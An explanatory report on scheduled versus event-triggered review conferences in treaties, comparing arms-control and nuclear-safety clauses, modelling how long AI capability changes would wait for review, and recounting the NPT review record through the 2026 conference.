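# Scheduled and event-triggered treaty review for fast-moving technology

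## What is a review conference, and who can call one?

A review conference is a meeting of a treaty's parties to judge how the treaty is working and whether it needs strengthening or change. Negotiators began to write such conferences into arms control treaties in the late 1960s, and later agreements on nuclear safety and the environment provided for similar meetings. Parties need these meetings because a treaty's wording stays the same after signature while the things it regulates change. For instance, a laboratory technique may become cheap, or a country may leave a military alliance.

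Treaties bring their parties together for review in two main ways, on a schedule or on a trigger. Scheduled review happens on dates fixed in advance, regardless of events. The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, meet this way every five years. Under an event trigger, the parties must meet if a defined event occurs. A request trigger allows one party, or a set fraction of the parties, to require a meeting. A meeting outside the regular schedule is called an extraordinary conference, or in some treaties a special session or special conference. A hybrid clause sets a regular cycle and also allows earlier review on a trigger.

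The choice between these designs affects the review lag, which is the time between a relevant change and the opening of a conference that can consider it. On a five-year cycle, a change just after one conference may have to wait almost five years for the next. That could be too long for an international agreement on artificial intelligence, because its parties would have to deal with capability surprises, which are advances in what AI systems can do that the parties did not expect when they set the terms. A trigger can shorten the wait, but it also gives someone the power to summon all the other parties, and a government may use that power for purposes that have little to do with review.

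### Parties, depositaries and consensus

A party is a state that has formally accepted a treaty's obligations, usually by signing and then ratifying it, or by acceding later. Signature alone does not make a state a party, so a threshold of "one third of the parties" excludes every state that signed but never ratified.

A treaty's obligations begin when it enters into force, which usually requires a set number of ratifications. Article 15 of the United Nations' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2017) requires fifty ratifications or accessions, then a 90-day wait. The fiftieth came on 24 October 2020, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Treaty overview*, and the treaty took effect on 22 January 2021. Some negotiators also specify which states must ratify. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency, required 22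 ratifications, 17 of them from states with a reactor that had already run. The first review is commonly scheduled a set number of years after entry into force, so slow ratification delays it too.

The depositary is the government or organisation that keeps the treaty text and receives formal requests and notices. Several Cold War treaties have three depositaries: the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union (now Russia) and the United States. The Netherlands is the depositary for the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The work is mostly clerical. Under the usual wording, the depositary "shall convene" a conference once enough parties have asked for one, so it cannot refuse.

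Consensus means that a conference adopts a decision if no party formally objects, so a single objection blocks it. Consensus is slightly weaker than unanimity because a party that dislikes a text may let it through by staying silent.

### How review differs from amendment, withdrawal and expiry

The NPT is a convenient example because it has separate provisions for all four. Under Article VIII(3), the parties meet to review how the treaty is operating and whether they are realising its purposes (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). They may finish with a declaration or a programme of work, but they cannot change the treaty's text.

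Changing the treaty's text requires an amendment, which is much harder. Any party may propose one, and if a third of the parties ask, the depositaries must convene a conference to consider it. A majority of all the parties must then approve it, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party that sat on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the depositaries circulated the text. The same combination of states must also ratify the amendment before it takes effect, and it then applies only to the states that have ratified it.

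A party can withdraw on its own. Under Article X of the NPT, it must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and state the extraordinary events that it regards as having jeopardised its supreme interests. Expiry ends the treaty for every party. The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of the parties was to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a further fixed period or periods. On 11 May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The Biological Weapons Convention and the nuclear ban treaty have been of unlimited duration from the start. Because no expiry date forces their parties to reconsider the terms, the parties rely more on review conferences to do so.

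Other treaties separate review from amendment less clearly, so a meeting's name doesn't reliably indicate its powers. Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety can consider a proposed amendment at a review meeting or an extraordinary meeting if the depositary has circulated the text at least 90 days beforehand. Parties to the nuclear ban treaty can adopt amendments at a review conference if two-thirds of all the parties vote for them.

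### Why states provide for review

States build review into treaties because they are uncertain about the future and expect to learn. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist, set out the logic in "Loosening the Ties that Bind" (2001). Governments often cannot tell in advance how an agreement will divide the gains between them, and a government that fears being locked into a bad deal may refuse to sign. A limited term followed by renegotiation lets them start cooperating, see how the gains fall, and adjust. Renegotiation takes time and political effort, so doing it constantly would waste much of the benefit. Koremenos used the NPT as her main historical case. Its 25-year term was a compromise between the superpowers, which wanted a permanent treaty, and non-nuclear states that hesitated to give up nuclear weapons forever.

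In "The Rational Design of International Institutions" (2001), Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal turned this reasoning into general conjectures. States will want more flexibility when they are less certain about the state of the world and when they disagree more sharply over who gains. They will build in less of it as the number of parties grows, because renegotiation among many governments is difficult. These conjectures conflict for a treaty that covers a fast-moving technology and seeks worldwide membership, since uncertainty favours more flexibility and a large membership favours less. The paper also distinguishes two forms of flexibility. An escape clause lets a party under pressure set aside an obligation while the treaty stays in force, and a renegotiation provision lets the parties change the terms themselves. Review conferences are closer to a weak form of renegotiation,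 because most of them cannot amend anything.

Learning is probably only part of the explanation. The negotiating history in the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological … Weapons*, its page on the Biological Weapons Convention, shows that the Soviet Union and its allies wanted a single treaty covering both biological and chemical weapons. They accepted a biological treaty in 1971, and the final text includes a promise to keep negotiating on chemical weapons. Article XII, the review clause, specifically lists that promise among the matters for review. A review date can therefore give states that settled for less than they wanted a set time to ask about progress on what was left out.

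### Convening rule, mandate and decision rule

Three rules govern any review conference, and discussions of treaty review often confuse them. The convening rule determines who or what brings about the conference and how soon it must open. The mandate sets what the conference may discuss and what it may decide. The decision rule sets how much agreement the conference needs to act, such as consensus or a two-thirds vote.

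The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which prohibits nuclear tests everywhere except underground, shows that states able to call a conference may not be able to change the treaty. It has no review clause. Article II, as published in the UK Government's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and under Water* (1964), allows any party to propose an amendment and requires the depositaries to convene a conference to consider it if one third of the parties request one. The amendment needs the approval of a majority of all the parties, including the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and the United States. A group of small states can therefore bring about a conference that all three powers oppose, but any one of the three can block the amendment.

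A majority of the parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety can call an extraordinary meeting, but under the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Rules of Procedure and Financial Rules* (2025) the parties decide matters of substance by consensus. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members decide by a two-thirds vote when consensus fails.

Scheduled and triggered review differ in how a conference is convened, but the result often depends on the rule for making decisions once it meets. The Fifth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention opened in November 2001, the year the parties had set for it. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Background information document submitted by the Implementation Support Unit* (2018) records that the delegates could not adopt a final report and adjourned for a year, a problem that no better convening rule would have solved.

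### The main clauses compared

Seven clauses cover most of the range in arms control and nuclear safety. The Chemical Weapons Convention's clause is in *CWC Treaty Article 08*, but it has to be read with the *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the States Parties* (2013) of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, because the limits on the agenda are in those rules. The CFE clause is on the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) page *Extraordinary Conference of the States Parties to the CFE Treaty* (2007).

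| Clause | Threshold | Deadline for opening | Permitted agenda | Text published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, Article VIII(3) | None for the first review; a majority of the parties for each later one | First review five years after entry into force; later ones at five-year intervals | Operation of the treaty | UNODA |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article XII | None for the first review; a majority of the parties to hold it early | Five years after entry into force; no deadline for an early conference | Operation of the convention, including the promise on chemical weapons and new science and technology | U.S. Department of State |
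| Partial Test Ban Treaty, Article II | One third of the parties, once a party has proposed an amendment | None | The proposed amendment | UK Government |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety, Article 23 | A majority vote at a meeting, or one party's written request with the support of a majority | For a written request, six months after it has gone to the parties and the secretariat has notice of majority support | No limit in the article; under the rules, the provisional agenda takes account of matters in the request | IAEA |
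| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VIII(12) | A decision of the Conference, a request from the Executive Council, or one member's request with the support of one third | 30 days after the Director-General receives a request, unless it specifies otherwise | Only items in the request or decision; a two-thirds vote can add urgent ones | OPCW |
| CFE Treaty, Article XXI(2) | One party | 15 days after the depositary receives the request | The circumstances in the request and their effect on the treaty | OSCE |
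| Nuclear ban treaty, Article 8(3) | One party's written request with the support of at least one third | None | No special limit; the general remit is the treaty's application and further disarmament measures | United Nations |

The regular reviews in the first two rows depend in large part on later agreement among the parties. Article XII of the BWC provides for only one conference, as the BWC Implementation Support Unit points out, although even UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* summarises it as a review every five years. The parties have had to arrange the others as they went along. In 1980 they decided to hold a second conference between 1985 and 1990, and at the third, in 1991, they first recommended a review at least every five years. The NPT's text does include the five-year interval, but a majority of the parties still has to propose each conference after the first.

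Parties can also create triggers by agreement, without amending the treaty. At the same 1991 conference, they set up a group of experts on verification and decided that a majority of parties could call a conference to examine its report. A majority did so, and the Special Conference met in September 1994. This route remains open. The BWC's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) restates that the group's recommendations may go to the Tenth Review Conference, or to an earlier Special Conference if the parties request one.

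A lower fraction can still require more governments to agree if the treaty has more members. One third of the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention came to 64 states when OPCW (2018) counted support for a special session. The Convention on Nuclear Safety had 95 parties in April 2024, according to the IAEA's *CNS Technical Booklet* (2024), so a majority would be 48.

When parties to the nuclear safety convention vote at a meeting on whether to hold an extraordinary one, abstentions count as votes, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. Suppose all 95 parties attend, and 40 vote in favour, 20 vote against, and 35 abstain. An ordinary procedural motion would pass, since the rules normally ignore abstentions, but the motion for an extraordinary meeting would fail because 40 is less than half of 95.

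Treaties differ in when the deadline for holding a requested meeting starts, and some set no deadline. Under the chemical weapons rules, the 30 days start when the Director-General receives the request, so the required third of members must declare their support within that period. The Executive Council has nine days to draw up the agenda and members must have 21 days' notice of the opening, which together take up all 30 days. In 2018 eleven states made their request on 29 May and the session opened on 26 June. For a written request under the nuclear safety convention, the six months start only after a majority has declared its support, and nothing limits how long that may take. The rules of procedure appear to count from the request itself, but the convention prevails if the two conflict. The Partial Test Ban Treaty and the nuclear ban treaty require a meeting once the threshold of support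 is reached, but set no deadline for holding it.

The clauses with the shortest deadlines also have narrow agendas. The OPCW's *Provisional Agenda of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) had a single substantive item, on upholding the ban on the use of chemical weapons. Adding an urgent item takes a two-thirds vote at a special session but only a simple majority at a regular one. A narrow agenda suits a short deadline because delegations with only two to four weeks to prepare need to know what they are preparing for. The Partial Test Ban Treaty's clause also has a narrow agenda, but it sets no deadline.

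Almost all of these are scheduled reviews or request triggers, and event triggers are rare. The nuclear ban treaty has one in Article 4(6). The UN Secretary-General must convene an extraordinary meeting if a state that has nuclear weapons, or gave them up after the treaty's adoption in July 2017, joins before the parties have designated an authority to verify the weapons' elimination. Joining a treaty is a formal act with a date, so nobody needs to investigate whether it has occurred. A technical advance would be much harder to write into a clause.

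### Article XXI of the CFE Treaty, step by step

The CFE Treaty of 1990 limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons in Europe. It divided its members into two groups, which matched NATO and the Warsaw Pact when the treaty was signed, and it eventually had 30 parties. Its review article provides for review on a schedule, on request and in response to an event, each with its own timetable.

Paragraph 1 requires the Netherlands, as depositary, to convene a review conference 46 months after entry into force and every five years after that. No party has to propose these conferences, which makes the cycle firmer than the NPT's.

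Under paragraph 2, a party that believes "exceptional circumstances" have arisen can trigger a conference by sending the depositary a request, with its reasons so that the other parties can prepare. No other party has to support the request, and the depositary doesn't assess whether the circumstances are exceptional, because that is for the requesting party to judge. The conference must open within 15 days and discuss the circumstances in the request and their effect on the treaty's operation. It lasts at most three weeks unless the delegates decide otherwise. The paragraph gives one example of such circumstances, a state's announcement that it intends to leave its group or join the other one, but a party must still request the conference. Russia made a request under this paragraph on 28 May 2007, and the conference opened on 12 June, the last day allowed.

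Under paragraph 3, three parties acting together can require a conference on a proposed amendment, and the conference must open within 21 days of their requests. One government can therefore get a complaint heard, but it needs two others to bring all the parties together to consider an amendment.

Paragraph 4 contains the event trigger. If a party gives notice that it is withdrawing, the depositary must convene a conference within 21 days, without waiting for a request, to consider the questions the withdrawal raises. Since the treaty requires 150 days' notice of withdrawal, the remaining parties would have about four months after the conference opened to change the departing state's mind or settle their own response. Under the NPT, a withdrawing state must explain its decision in writing, but its notice does not oblige anyone to convene a meeting.

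Paragraph 4 is worded precisely, so its trigger is hard to dispute but also easy to avoid. On 14 July 2007, a month after the extraordinary conference ended, Russia announced that it would suspend its implementation of the treaty after 150 days. NTI records this as a suspension, and paragraph 4 refers only to withdrawal, so the announcement did not by itself oblige the Netherlands to call the parties together again.

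## How long does a change wait for review under each design?

The CFE Treaty's 15-day deadline understates how long a change waits for triggered review, because the 15 days start only after a government has noticed the change and decided to act on it. A fair comparison with a five-year cycle would measure both waits from the date of the change.

### The lag model

If a treaty's conferences open every T months and a relevant change is equally likely to happen at any point in the cycle, the mean wait until the next conference is T/2 months and the longest is T. The mean wait is 30 months for a five-year cycle, 18 months for a three-year cycle and six months for an annual cycle. These figures assume that conferences open on time, but the NPT's 2020 conference did not open until August 2022.

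Under a trigger, three periods add up. D is the time the parties take to detect the change, G is the time they take to gather the necessary requests, and N is the time for notice and preparation. G is zero for an event trigger, and also for a request trigger that one party can use alone. The trigger is quicker on average if

D + G + N < T/2.

The break-even lag is therefore 30 months for a five-year cycle, 18 months for a three-year cycle and six months for an annual one. A trigger brings a particular change to review sooner only if its total lag is shorter than the time left before the next scheduled conference. If the lag is L months and the cycle is T months, this is true for a share 1 − L/T of changes. With a one-month lag, the share is 98% for a five-year cycle, 97% for a three-year cycle and 92% for an annual one. With a 12-month lag, it falls to 80% for a five-year cycle and 67% for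 a three-year cycle, while an annual cycle is always at least as quick as the trigger.

A one-month target would be hard to meet. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows 30 days to convene a special session, which would leave no time to detect the change. Under the CFE rule, governments would have about two weeks to notice a change and request a review.

The condition also favors scheduled review by assuming that a conference can consider any change that comes before its opening day. In practice, someone must detect the change and delegates need time to study it before they can discuss it. If both designs rely on the same detection and need the same preparation, D and N lengthen both waits equally and don't affect which is shorter. The trigger is then quicker on average whenever gathering requests takes less than half a cycle. The stricter condition applies only if preparing for a scheduled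 conference would itself reveal the change, for example because each party has to submit a report.

Opening a conference doesn't change any rules. Under both designs, states must still negotiate a decision and bring it into force, which can take a long time. The nuclear ban treaty, for example, took about 42 months to go from adoption to entry into force. If a decision on new AI rules took as long, the mean time from change to new rule would be 72 months under a five-year cycle and 43 months under a one-month trigger. The trigger would make the mean wait for a conference 30 times shorter, but it would shorten the total by only 29 months, or about 40%. Fast convening therefore matters most when the mandate lets a conference take decisions that need no ratification, as the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention did when they set up a group of verification experts in 1991.

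One estimate of how short the lag needs to be comes from *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), which recommends four months' notice for withdrawal from an agreement that caps the computing power used to train a model. Finke reasons that a country outside the agreement might obtain enough chips to match its members, that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, and that members need enough time to stay ahead. Four months is short for a treaty but not exceptional, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 agreements. If four months is also the longest a change can safely wait for review, a five-year cycle would open a review in time for only 7% of changes, a three-year cycle for 11% and an annual cycle for 33%. A schedule could guarantee a review within four months only with a conference every four months.

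### How much can grow during the wait

Measuring a wait in months understates the problem when the technology under review grows exponentially. If a measure of AI capability doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(w/d) over a wait of w months, so each additional d months of waiting doubles that factor.

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model has an even chance of completing. METR runs each model on more than a hundred software tasks, pays skilled people to attempt most of the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human times. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. When METR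 introduced its current set of tasks in January 2026, it estimated that the time horizon's doubling time was 130.8 days, or about 4.3 months, for models since 2023 (METR 2026). Rounding that to d = 4 gives the following figures.

| Design | Mean wait | Growth over the mean wait | Longest wait | Growth over the longest wait | Average growth over all possible waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year cycle | 30 months | 181-fold | 60 months | 32,768-fold | about 3,150-fold |
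| Three-year cycle | 18 months | 23-fold | 36 months | 512-fold | about 82-fold |
| One-year cycle | 6 months | 2.8-fold | 12 months | 8-fold | about 3.4-fold |
| One-month trigger | 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.2-fold |

The average growth over all possible waits, in the last column, is (d / (T ln 2)) × (2^(T/d) − 1). It is much larger than the growth over the mean wait because lengthening a wait adds far more growth than shortening it by the same amount removes. On a five-year cycle, for example, a change that waits 20 months sees 32-fold growth and one that waits 40 months sees 1,024-fold growth. Their average growth is 528-fold, while growth over their average wait of 30 months is only 181-fold. One change in five waits more than four years, and these changes account for seven-eighths of the overall average. The 181-fold figure describes the median change, so it is the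 better guide to an ordinary case, while the 3,150-fold figure mostly reflects changes that come soon after a conference closes.

All these multiples are sensitive to the doubling time because it appears in an exponent. Using the exact figure of 130.8 days lowers the 181-fold multiple to 126-fold. METR's earlier task set gave a doubling time of 165.3 days for the same period, which would lower it to 46-fold. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous LessWrong analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the estimates to allow for uncertainty in human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a doubling time 10% longer or shorter would still turn 181-fold into roughly 113-fold or 323-fold. The ranking of the designs is the same in every case.

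A model's time horizon is measured in hours of human work on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear success criteria, so a horizon 181 times longer doesn't make a model 181 times as dangerous. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across other kinds of work. Equal multiples may not be equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

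Danger also depends on who can use a model, what defences exist, and whether the model can complete every step of a harmful task. A small improvement that supplies a missing step may add more danger than a large improvement elsewhere. It is therefore safer to treat the multiples as a rough guide to how outdated the parties' last assessment will be when they meet than as a measure of danger.

### The pace of AI progress in 2026

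ARC-AGI-3 shows how much can change between conferences. It is a set of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on using as few moves as people do. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every game, while frontier models scored under 1% in March 2026. By November, eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. The chance of a conference falling in any given eight-month period is 13% on a five-year cycle, 22% on a three-year cycle and 67% on an annual one. Delegates who met in March 2026 on a five-year cycle would have relied on a figure that was obsolete by the end of the year, and would not meet again until 2031.

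The pace may also change between conferences. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

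The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so treaty parties reading the public version could not retrace all of METR's reasoning.

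At 1.9 times the earlier pace, a fixed five-year cycle covers as much progress as nine and a half years did before. To keep the same amount of progress between conferences, the parties would have to shorten the cycle to about 32 months, or to about 43 months on the lower estimate of 1.4. They would probably need a conference to agree on the shorter cycle.

A constant doubling time may be too cautious an assumption. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that capabilities depend on training compute as well as on better methods, so a doubling of overall progress implies that methods are improving two to three times as fast. Better methods also depend on both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. She estimates that AI must have made that labour four to nine times as productive, and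 perhaps ten times by now, because the easier ideas are found first. If better models raise that productivity further, d will shrink during a cycle and growth over long waits will exceed the figures in the table.

There is also evidence that progress on real work is much slower than these measures suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolated time horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times the horizon observed at OpenAI and 41 times the one observed at Google. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend implied. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that several capability measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but it warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose correctness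 is harder to verify. If the relevant doubling time were a year, growth over the mean wait would be 5.7-fold on a five-year cycle and 2.8-fold on a three-year cycle. Waiting for the next conference would still be a problem, but the case for a one-month trigger would be much weaker.

The assessment of Anthropic also suggests a realistic detection time. METR dates the faster pace from October 2025 and published its findings in November 2026, 13 months later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic had put the speed-up at no less than 1.5 times in a model report only six weeks earlier. With 13 months for detection and one for convening, the trigger's total lag is 14 months. That is shorter than the mean wait of 18 months on a three-year cycle but longer than the six months on an annual cycle. If the annual conference also had to wait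 for METR's findings, though, its mean lag would be longer, at 19 months.

### Periodic and event-based sampling

Control engineers have studied a similar choice, between correcting a system at regular intervals and correcting it when it has strayed too far. Karl Johan Åström and Bo Bernhardsson compared the two in "Comparison of Riemann and Lebesgue Sampling for First Order Stochastic Systems" (2002). In the simplest case they considered, a quantity should stay at zero but wanders at random, and a controller can return it to zero instantly. A periodic controller resets it every *h* units of time, while an event-based controller resets it whenever it reaches a distance *a* from zero in either direction.

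Suppose the variance of the deviation grows by one unit per unit of time after each correction. Under periodic control, the variance rises steadily from zero to h and then resets, so the mean squared deviation is h/2. Under event-based control, the quantity takes a² units of time on average to reach the limit, and the mean squared deviation is a²/6. A fair comparison requires both controllers to make equally many corrections, so a² must equal h. The event-based controller's mean squared deviation is then h/6, a third of the periodic controller's. The periodic controller does worse because it makes some corrections when the quantity is already near zero and doesn't correct large deviations until the interval ends.

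For a treaty, the deviation is the mismatch between its terms and the world, and each correction is a conference. In the lag model, a trigger can bring parties together sooner. The sampling result also implies that triggered review can keep that mismatch smaller without more conferences. That would matter to foreign ministries with small delegations.

The result, however, depends on assumptions that a treaty body may not meet. One assumption is that each correction is immediate and complete, but many review conferences end without agreement. Delay alone weakens the result but does not reverse it. If conferences happen every five years on average and each opens a year after the limit is reached, the advantage falls from a factor of 3 to about 1.7 under the same equations. It disappears only when the delay is as long as the average interval between conferences.

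Åström and Bernhardsson's assumption about the sensor is a more serious problem. Their controller observes the deviation continuously and without error, whereas METR's evaluations usually take at least one to two weeks, publication can come much later, and METR does not cover every notable model. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A model that started at GPT-5's level and doubled its time horizon every four months would pass that limit in about eleven months, so most of the growth during a five-year cycle would happen above the range METR can measure reliably. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

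A benchmark can also overstate what a model can do. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that frontier models had trained, deliberately or not, on so many tasks resembling its two earlier tests that high scores no longer showed an ability to handle new problems. A trigger tied to such a score could call an unnecessary review, and one tied to a saturated test might never call one. Scheduled review has an advantage here because the parties meet even if all monitoring fails, whereas a pure trigger sets no limit on how long an undetected change can wait.

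### Slow drift and clustered shocks

Both the lag model and the sampling result suit changes that arrive unpredictably. They work less well for slow drift, where many small steps add up but none stands out. A government that wanted to use a request trigger would have to explain why this month differs from the last, which might be difficult under a clause like the CFE Treaty's, which requires exceptional circumstances. It could easily put off the request several times because the case would look slightly stronger each month, whereas a scheduled conference takes place without any government having to decide when to ask for it.

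Parties may not be able to tell whether a change was a drift or a shock. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models make a sustained acceleration much harder to deny. Parties with access only to public data might therefore look for a single event when the trend had changed.

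A numerical threshold can make gradual change trigger a review. If the parties must meet whenever a measure has grown eightfold since their last conference, and it doubles every four months, they will meet once a year. If growth is perfectly steady, this is the same as an annual cycle, and the threefold advantage in the sampling result disappears because it came from randomness. The threshold is still useful if the pace changes. If the doubling time fell to two months, the parties would meet every six months without having to renegotiate the interval.

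Clustered shocks create the opposite problem of too many events to handle. Within four weeks in April and May 2026, METR added time-horizon measurements for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it still had none then for three other recent models. If the release of each of the three measured models had met the conditions of an event trigger, the parties would have had to hold three conferences in about three weeks. A scheduled conference can consider all three releases together, and its mean wait is the same however many changes occur.

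Queueing theory can be used to estimate the delay when triggered conferences pile up. Suppose each conference occupies governments for two months, they can handle only one at a time, and qualifying events arrive at random. If an event arrives every four months on average, the queue adds a mean delay of one month. If one arrives every two and a half months, the mean delay rises to four months, so a change that would otherwise wait one month for review waits about five, hardly better than the six-month mean wait under an annual cycle. If events arrive more often than every two months on average, the backlog keeps growing.

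Governments can avoid a queue of events awaiting review by dealing with several at one conference, but this is difficult when the agenda is narrow, as in a special session under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

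## What has the five-year cycle produced in the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The lag model measures how soon a conference opens, but not what the parties achieve there. The parties to the NPT held eleven review conferences between 1975 and 2026, and six of them, including the last three, ended without an agreed outcome.

### How the cycle works

Until 1995, Article VIII(3) required a majority of the parties to propose each new review conference, and they did so every five years. In 1995, as part of the bargain over extending the treaty indefinitely, the parties adopted Decision 1, which made the five-year cycle regular. It also provides for a Preparatory Committee, open to all parties, that normally meets for ten working days in each of the three years before a review. With the four-week conference, a full cycle takes 50 working days.

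The preparatory sessions have decided little. *Further strengthening the review process* (2010), a working paper by Canada and 16 other states for that year's review conference, criticizes the first two sessions for rarely taking substantive decisions, although nothing in the treaty prevents them from doing so. Parties wait for the review conference instead. The third session is supposed to produce recommendations for the conference but often fails to. In spring 2025, it adopted neither recommendations nor its chair's draft decision on reforming the review process, according to Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations* (2025).

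The parties act by consensus out of habit. Their rules of procedure allow a two-thirds vote on substantive matters if attempts at consensus fail, but the parties have never held one. A vote would probably gain them little, because a nuclear-weapon state could ignore a declaration it had opposed.

### The record from 1975 to 2026

NTI's *The NPT Review Process*, UNIDIR's *Unpacking the challenge of consensus at the NPT Review Conference* and the Arms Control Association's *10th NPT Review Conference* (2022) together cover the conferences up to 2022.

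| Conference | Outcome | Deciding issue |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Final declaration, with reservations | Pace of nuclear disarmament |
| 1980 | None agreed | Disarmament, above all a ban on nuclear tests |
| 1985 | Final declaration that recorded disagreement on testing | Test ban |
| 1990 | None agreed | Test ban |
| 1995 | Indefinite extension, two other decisions and a resolution on the Middle East; no agreed review | Terms of the extension; disarmament |
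| 2000 | Final document with 13 disarmament steps | Commitments by the nuclear-weapon states |
| 2005 | None agreed | Agenda, and whether to stand by the commitments of 1995 and 2000 |
| 2010 | 64-point action plan; no agreed review | Disarmament, and a conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction |
| 2015 | None agreed; Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States objected | The Middle East zone |
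| 2022 (due in 2020) | None agreed; Russia objected | Russia's occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine |
| 2026 | None agreed; the president did not propose a text for adoption | Whether to name Iran |

Only the 1975, 1985 and 2000 conferences agreed on a review of how the treaty had been working, which is the task Article VIII(3) gives them. In 1995 and 2010 the parties agreed on what to do next but not on how the previous five years had gone. In 2010 the president issued the review part as his own reflections, which did not necessarily represent the views of all the parties. Even if the 2031 conference agrees on a review, 31 years will have passed since the last one.

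The causes of failure at review conferences have changed. The UN General Assembly was divided when it endorsed the NPT in 1968, by 95 votes to four with 21 abstentions. PIR Center's *The Experience of the NPT Review Process and the 2022 Review Conference* (2023) traces the failures to agree on a final document in the first 25 years to the same divisions. Those early disputes were about disarmament, which is an obligation in the treaty itself. The last three conferences broke down over regional conflicts. The 2015 failure was especially odd because, according to Acheson in *Uprising* (2015), three parties blocked the text on behalf of Israel, which has never joined the treaty.

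The five-year schedule has also slipped. The tenth conference was scheduled to run from 27 April to 22 May 2020, but the Covid-19 pandemic delayed its opening until 1 August 2022, 27 months late. More than seven years therefore passed between the end of the ninth conference and the start of the tenth.

### The 2026 conference

Diplomats from 130 of the treaty's 191 parties met in New York for a review conference from 27 April to 22 May 2026. At the 2022 conference, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the draft outcome became public only in the final week. The 2026 president, Do Hung Viet, Vietnam's ambassador to the UN, wanted to give delegates more time to negotiate, so he circulated a 13-page "zero draft" on 6 May, in the second week. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026) describes it as a good basis for consensus.

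Four revised versions followed. Elbahtimy (2026) reports in *The Clock Ticks Down* that Viet hoped the conference's three main committees would refine the text, but delegations mostly turned their national positions into amendments. After the second revision, Viet asked for comments in order, starting with the preamble. Delegations did not finish the preamble in two full sessions on 18 May, and Viet moved the talks behind closed doors the next day. Elbahtimy argues that delegations have different priorities and need to trade across issues, which they cannot do one paragraph at a time.

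The third revision, on 21 May, cut the operative paragraphs from 93 to 45. The fourth came out around midnight at the start of the last day and was only eight pages long. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) reported in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that Viet had removed the paragraphs on North Korea and on safety principles for the Zaporizhzhia plant, apparently because of Russian objections. He had also removed a paragraph on the stationing of nuclear weapons in allied countries.

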